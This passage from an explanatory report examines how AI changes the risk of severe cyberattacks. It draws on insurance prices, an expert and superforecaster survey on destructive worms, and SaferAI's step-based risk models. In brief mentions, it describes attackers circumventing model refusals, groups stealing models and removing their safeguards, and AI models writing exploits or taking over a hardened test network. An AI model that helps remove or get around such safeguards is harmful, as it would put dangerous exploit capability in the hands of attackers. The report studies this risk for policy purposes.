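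People in the industry don't all agree that the risk is low. Analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter are more worried about AI than Williamson is. They and Williamson all work for companies that earn money from this risk, and it isn't obvious which way that would bias them. A broker sells more cover when clients are worried, but an insurer also has to reassure the investors who supply its capital.

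Other markets have given equally unclear signals. Aldasoro and colleagues found that when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the shares of cybersecurity companies fell far below what their usual relationship to the Nasdaq 100 index would predict. If investors had expected only more attacks, the shares should have risen, because demand for security products would grow. Most commentators thought investors feared that AI would make existing products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that companies may use the new models to defend themselves and need fewer outside products.

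Catastrophe bonds could provide a somewhat better test, because each one specifies the event that triggers a loss. Suppose a bond pays 8 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, and investors lose everything if the event occurs. They would be unlikely to buy it if they thought the yearly chance was above 8%, so the price puts a rough ceiling on their estimate. Outsiders can't tell from the price whether investors think the chance is 1% or 3%, because they don't know how much of the 8 points is a reward for taking the risk. If the bond covers only losses to one insurer's clients, or excludes attacks by states, the ceiling doesn't apply to the chance of a severe cyber event of any kind.

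Cyber insurance policies cap the payout and exclude some of the worst attacks, so a low premium is mostly evidence that insurers have limited their own losses. Low prices would be much more reassuring if insurers offered high limits, covered attacks by states and failures of major cloud providers, and promised the same terms for several years. An insurer offering those terms would lose a lot of money if it had underestimated the risk of rare, very damaging events.

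## Expert forecasts and step-by-step risk models

Neither past losses nor insurance prices show how much AI has changed the risk of a very damaging attack, so some researchers have asked people to estimate it. Halstead and Righetti did this for destructive worms with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. Besides the questions about attackers' skill and willingness, they asked how likely a worm was to cause $10 billion in damage in 2026 and how much that probability would change if AI improved.

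### A survey about worms

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people. Some had expertise in cybersecurity and AI's effects on it. The others were *superforecasters*, people who have scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants received an average of about $700. They read a 16-page version of GovAI's research that left out GovAI's estimates so that these would not influence their answers.

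In July and August 2025, 13 forecasters and eight experts responded, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version of the survey. A second round followed in December 2025 and January 2026, after Anthropic had disclosed the Chinese spying campaign that used Claude. Thirteen forecasters and four experts responded to that round, which covered only attackers' abilities and willingness. All the forecasts of damage therefore date from the summer of 2025, and at most eight experts contributed to them.

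Participants considered two hypothetical scenarios for 2026. In the first, AI had stopped improving. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best models enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to find flaws and write elite exploits for them within three months of full-time work. Participants also assumed that these models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

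The second condition is extreme. If there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, as the survey suggests, 2,500 to 25,000 people could write a kind of exploit that attackers are known to have used only about nine times between 2020 and 2025.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, if AI stops improving | about 12% | about 5% |
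| The same, if a quarter of professional hackers can write elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, if AI stops improving | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if a quarter of professional hackers can write elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti report that the estimated chance of a $10 billion worm rose by a factor of 3.5 among experts and three among forecasters, which implies the figures of 12% and 5% in the first row. The two groups agreed much more closely on the relative increase than on the risk itself. The median forecaster's estimate with the better AI was barely higher than the median expert's estimate without it.

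Participants gave several reasons for the increase. Professional hackers are numerous and less restrained than the most capable states, and the main thing they lack is the exploit. Less skilled attackers are also more likely to cause enormous damage by accident. Some participants thought AI that helped individuals this much would also strengthen criminal groups and states. Others expected a dangerous period after each advance, until defenders caught up.

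### How a tiny probability can dominate an average

Halstead and Righetti consider the $15 billion and $10 billion baselines implausible, because worms have caused only about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. Small worms missing from the historical list could explain only part of the gap. Worms spread exponentially, so a few large ones, which the list includes, should account for most of the damage.

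The way these averages were calculated suggests another explanation. Participants gave a probability for each of several ranges of total damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by an amount of damage for that range and added the results. The median forecaster gave a 35% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion in 2026, and a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The median expert gave 20% and 0.095%.

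A 35% chance of $100 million to $1 billion adds between $35 million and $350 million to the average. A 0.1% chance of $1 trillion to $10 trillion adds between $1 billion and $10 billion. At the middle of that range the contribution is:

0.001 × $5.5 trillion = $5.5 billion

This $5.5 billion is more than half of the median forecaster's total of $10 billion. If someone who thought such a year practically impossible had answered 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the contribution would have been $550 million. Few people can reliably distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but here the choice between them changes the total by about $5 billion a year.

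Halstead and Righetti put the rough upper limit for damage from one worm today at $150 billion, so $1 trillion in damage would also take about seven worms of that size in the same year. Participants could change the calculated average if it didn't match their beliefs, and the table shows the averages they confirmed, so the high baselines are not just a mechanical error. But someone who has already accepted a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar year has little reason to object to the resulting average.

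The question about a single $10 billion worm avoids most of this problem, because participants didn't have to say how far above $10 billion the damage might go. Halstead and Righetti combined the answers with their own assumption that such a worm would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and got estimates of annual damage that are roughly in line with the record. The median expert's answer implies $2.4 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion. The median forecaster's implies $990 million, with an interval from $110 million to $7.8 billion.

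The ratio between the two scenarios' risk estimates is more trustworthy than either estimate alone. If a participant overestimated the damage tenfold in both scenarios, the error would cancel out in the ratio. The estimate that better AI would multiply the risk by roughly three to five could therefore be right even if the baselines are wrong, as long as participants made similar errors in both scenarios.

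### Forecasts that events cannot settle

The 41% estimate applies only if a quarter of professional hackers can write elite exploits with openly available AI, so it isn't the experts' estimate of the risk in the real 2026. The participants also gave it before Anthropic had developed Mythos. Halstead and Righetti don't think the condition held when they published, partly because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. One of Mythos's exploits gave an attacker complete control of a remote machine without any action by the victim, but it worked on FreeBSD, an operating system with far fewer than 10 million exposed machines.

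The estimates of 12% and 5% don't describe the real 2026 either, because they assume that AI stopped improving in mid-2025. Neither scenario came true, so nobody can check the forecasts against what happened that year. Even if one scenario had, a year without a $10 billion worm would have been weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy, because the experts' figures imply an 88% chance of such a year in the first scenario and a 59% chance in the second.

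A future worm might not settle a question like this either. Halstead and Righetti's credible range for NotPetya's damage is $3 billion to $10 billion, so an exact repeat would count as a $10 billion worm only at the top of that range. The most careful study of NotPetya's costs came out six years after the attack. To learn from their mistakes, forecasters would need a question that specifies in advance who will estimate the damage, by what method and by what date.

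Forecasts of other large losses have similar problems. Anthropic's reported warning that Mythos would make large-scale attacks much more likely was too vague to score. A forecast that at least one cyberattack in 2026 would cost more than $1 billion is more specific, but scoring it would depend on whether the money stolen from Binance counts as a loss. If the forecast also required AI to have caused the loss, scoring it would also depend on how much the attackers needed Binance's internal AI tool.

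Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check, and two from this period look too cautious. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over its hardened network, but two of OpenAI's models did. Participants in GovAI's survey estimated when AI would let a quarter of professional hackers write elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti give the median expert's answer as 2031 in one place and 2032 in another, and the median forecaster's as 2029 or 2030. They now think these dates look conservative.

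Two examples are too few to show a general bias, and forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate the damage. An exploit that arrives five years earlier than forecast causes no loss if its developer keeps it from attackers.

### What safeguards and a head start might change

Halstead and Righetti also asked how much two policies would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm, compared with releasing the powerful model openly and without safeguards.

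Under the first policy, the developer keeps control of the model and people use it through the developer's service. The model refuses to find flaws or write exploits, and the developer tries to stop users from tricking it into helping. The developer's security can stop an individual hacker who makes a moderate effort to steal the model, but it may not stop a stronger attacker.

The second policy gives defenders a four-month head start. Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of bug hunters get an unrestricted version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests, while the public gets the restricted version. After four months, the developer releases the unrestricted version to everyone.

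The median expert and the median forecaster both thought each policy would reduce the risk. But participants disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. Halstead and Righetti found no clear consensus on which policy would work better.

Participants expected refusals to hinder hobbyists and individual professionals most, because stronger attackers could get around them. Developers can watch for suspicious use of their service, but a criminal searching for flaws can look much like a legitimate researcher. Many participants worried that a sophisticated group would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others, which could give thousands of weaker hackers the help the developer had refused them. Refusals also hinder defenders, who can't use the model to find flaws.

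Several participants doubted that four months was long enough for defenders to fix everything they found. Some also thought the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit, because attackers could then use the model for years.

Anthropic gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations and publicly released only a version with strong cyber safeguards, called Fable. This matched neither policy. Defenders got early access while Anthropic kept control of the model, whereas the head start that participants judged ended in open release. Their doubts about open release therefore don't apply to Anthropic's approach, but their concern about theft does.

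### The same risk from its parts

Halstead and Righetti also combined their separate estimates of attackers' ability, attackers' willingness and the damage from a worm into an estimate of the total risk. They wanted to see whether the result was similar to a direct estimate of the total, and which of the separate estimates caused people to disagree.

They used *Monte Carlo simulation* to account for uncertainty. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from a range of plausible values, then multiplies the values to get one possible result. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of results. Changing the shape of the ranges usually moved the median by less than 20%. Assuming each worm causes $1 billion to $150 billion in damage, they estimated that the powerful AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The upper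 end of the 90% intervals was 10 to 100 times the lower end.

The table uses a simpler calculation to show where the disagreement comes from. It multiplies the median estimates of the chances that a type of attacker can write an elite exploit, that it can build the rest of the worm, and that at least one such attacker is willing to launch it within a year. For the most capable states, these estimates are 94%, 98% and 35%, which multiply to about 32%. All the figures assume no further improvement in AI.

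| Yearly chance of a data-damaging worm from | GovAI | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal or terrorist group | 0.1% | 0.03% | 11% |
| A state such as North Korea | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| One of the most capable states | 3% | 32% | 5% |
| Any of these | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Individual hackers add less than 0.1% in every column. These totals are only a rough guide to Halstead and Righetti's results, because they come from multiplying medians rather than simulating each person's full range of answers. But they show that the groups disagree about both the size and the source of the danger. Experts are mainly worried about the most capable states, while forecasters are about equally worried about criminal groups and states like North Korea.

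The experts' total is hard to reconcile with the record. If the yearly chance had been 38% since 2009, we would expect such worms in six or seven of the 17 years to 2025, but they are recorded in only one, 2017, when both WannaCry and NotPetya appeared. Other worms might have failed or caused too little damage to be remembered, but probably not enough of them to explain the difference.

The main cause is the 35% estimate of willingness. The most capable states have probably been able to build such a worm since the late 1990s, yet Halstead and Righetti count only one such attack, NotPetya, in about 26 years, a rate of roughly 4% a year. The experts may have thought that states had become more aggressive. They may also have taken "willing" to mean that a state would consider using a worm in some circumstances, not that it would launch one that year, and a small difference in interpretation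 like this can multiply the final estimate several times over.

The medians are also sensitive to who took part, because only four experts answered these questions. Each median is the average of the middle two answers. Suppose the four had answered 2%, 10%, 60% and 80%. The median would be 35%, which is not close to any of their answers, and without the expert who said 60%, it would be 10%. The real answers were similarly split, with some experts giving states like North Korea a 1% to 5% chance of being able to write an elite exploit and several others giving more than 50%.

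Even the full range of four answers may not include the median answer of the whole profession. If four experts are chosen at random, each has a 50% chance of answering above that median, so the chance that all four do is 1 in 16. The chance that all four answer below it is the same, so the median would fall outside their range one time in eight. These experts were also not chosen at random. Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on earlier drafts of the research.

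The calculation also depends on how the model treats groups of attackers. It assumes that all attackers of one type are equally capable, which fits poorly with a scenario in which only a quarter of professional hackers can write elite exploits. With at least 10,000 professional hackers, at least one almost certainly has the ability, so entering 100% as the type's chance of having it would be more accurate than entering 25%. With GovAI's estimates of 8% for building the rest of the worm and 85% for willingness, the yearly chance from individual professionals is 6.8% if the modeller enters 100% and 1.7% if the modeller enters 25%.

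### SaferAI's nine models

The research organisation SaferAI divides cyber risk into smaller steps and covers more kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues describe its method, which aims to let analysts say, for example, with 90% confidence that a model with a certain test score would lead to more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. They compare this with aviation, where American regulators require that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can use such a number to set a limit, and critics can later check whether a forecast was badly wrong.

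SaferAI chose nine combinations of attacker, victim and type of attack, with advice from four cybersecurity experts. One is a criminal group's ransomware attack on a small company, and others involve states and infrastructure. For each, SaferAI first assumed that nobody used AI and estimated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. An expert then reviewed the figures.

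To estimate each attack's chance of success, SaferAI divided it into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. The catalogue distinguishes an attacker's aims, such as getting into a network, from the ways to achieve them, such as sending a deceptive email. SaferAI included only steps whose failure would stop the attack.

SaferAI then estimated how AI changes each number. It used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. SaferAI asked experts, for instance, to imagine a criminal group with a model that could solve every Cybench task up to a given difficulty, and to estimate the group's chance of getting into a small company's network. It repeated the question for harder tasks to get a curve that links test scores to the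 chance of success.

Nine experts did this for the ransomware model. In a process called a *Delphi study*, they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again. SaferAI then fitted a probability distribution to each expert's estimates and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. GovAI's participants didn't discuss their disagreements, so they couldn't discover that they had understood a question differently.

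The process took about eight weeks and cost around $10,000 for one risk model. For the others, SaferAI used language models to play the experts, and one human expert checked their estimates for implausible values. When SaferAI compared the two methods on the ransomware model, the language models' probabilities were close to the human ones. But their estimates of the increase in attackers, attempts and damage were lower, which made the total risk lower too. The gap grew as the test tasks got harder. The language models' estimates also showed less uncertainty than the human ones, particularly for very capable AI, where there is the least evidence.

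*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the expected damage from attackers with no AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with AI that can reliably solve every task in both test sets. In seven of the nine models, expected damage is higher with the late-2025 AI than with none. It is significantly higher still with the AI that can solve every task. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack all contribute to the increase, and none of them explains most of it. AI doesn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Of the 14 kinds of step in the catalogue, AI helps most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

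The ransomware model also suggests that an attacker's main difficulties change as AI improves. Without AI, gaining higher privileges is a greater obstacle than moving between machines, but with the AI of late 2025 it is a smaller one. If that is right, a company that spends its whole security budget on the step that is hardest for today's attackers might find that later AI has made a different step the hardest.

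SaferAI advises against using its exact figures to make decisions. Models have also improved greatly since the study, and the curve stops at an AI that solves every test task. Two models that solved every task would get the same risk estimate, even if only one could take over a hardened network like AISI's.

These models also provide less information about rare disasters than their method might suggest, because they estimate average yearly damage. Suppose experts all agree that an attack will cause a $10 billion loss once a century. The simulation would return an expected loss of $100 million a year every time, even though the actual loss would be $10 billion in one year out of 100. The spread of the simulation's results shows how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much losses vary from year to year. To estimate the probability of a very damaging year, a modeller would also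 have to simulate the number and size of the attacks in each year.

### Asking for the total or multiplying the steps

Critics of detailed models think it might be better to show experts the new AI system, tell them what it can do and ask how much damage they expect. Experts can consider reactions that a fixed formula leaves out. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. As losses grow, companies will improve their defences, and governments might intervene. SaferAI's models leave out this kind of feedback and assume that defences stay the same.

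The critics also argue that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model itself. Reporting only the product of the steps would then hide their most important disagreement, which is about how the researchers structured the model.

SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and may imagine different situations when a question is broad. Two people might give very different totals because one has attacks on hospitals in mind and the other attacks on banks. With narrow questions, a disagreement is more likely to be about the facts. A detailed model also shows which step contributes most to the risk, which a developer needs to know when choosing safeguards. SaferAI accepts that it may lose some of this advantage when it combines the answers, and it would like to use direct estimates to check its models.

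Halstead and Righetti cite evidence from forecasting research that dividing a question into parts can make estimates more accurate, but also that simple models usually do at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. For this reason, they used only a few factors. They also asked for an estimate of the total.

Their survey gives one of the few chances to compare the two methods. Multiplying the median expert's answers gives a 38% yearly chance of a data-damaging worm, while the direct question gave about 12% for one that costs at least $10 billion. These answers are consistent if about a third of such worms would cost that much. For forecasters, the figures are 26% and 5%, so the share would have to be about a fifth. The two methods therefore don't clearly contradict each other, but the direct answers fit the record of one worm of about that size in 17 years much better. The comparison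 is rough because the questions came from different rounds, and the first had twice as many experts.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the average success rates of each step also ignores that success at one step often makes success at the next more likely. In the earlier example of an attack with five steps that each work half the time, only 3% of attacks succeed if the steps are independent. But suppose half of the attackers are skilled and complete each step 90% of the time, while the others do so only 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attacks succeed, almost all of them by skilled attackers. Multiplying the averages would underestimate the success rate by a factor of nearly ten.

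Experts can avoid this error by considering only attackers who have completed the earlier steps. Most of those who complete the first step are skilled, so the right figure for the second step is 82%, not 50%. SaferAI defines its steps this way, but the condition is difficult to keep in mind when answering a long series of questions. An expert who forgets it and gives the average for all attackers will make the whole attack look much harder than it is.

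The uncertainties can also depend on each other. Suppose our estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage per success could each be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction. If all three errors are in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of 27. SaferAI's models treat such quantities as independent.

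With AI, the errors may well all be in the same direction. An AI model that is more capable than expected could simultaneously attract more attackers, let each make more attempts and help them choose richer victims. If the central estimate were $100 million a year, the upper end would be about $700 million if the errors were independent and $2.7 billion if they were all in the same direction. The assumption of independence therefore matters most for the high estimates, which determine whether a loss above $1 billion looks plausible.
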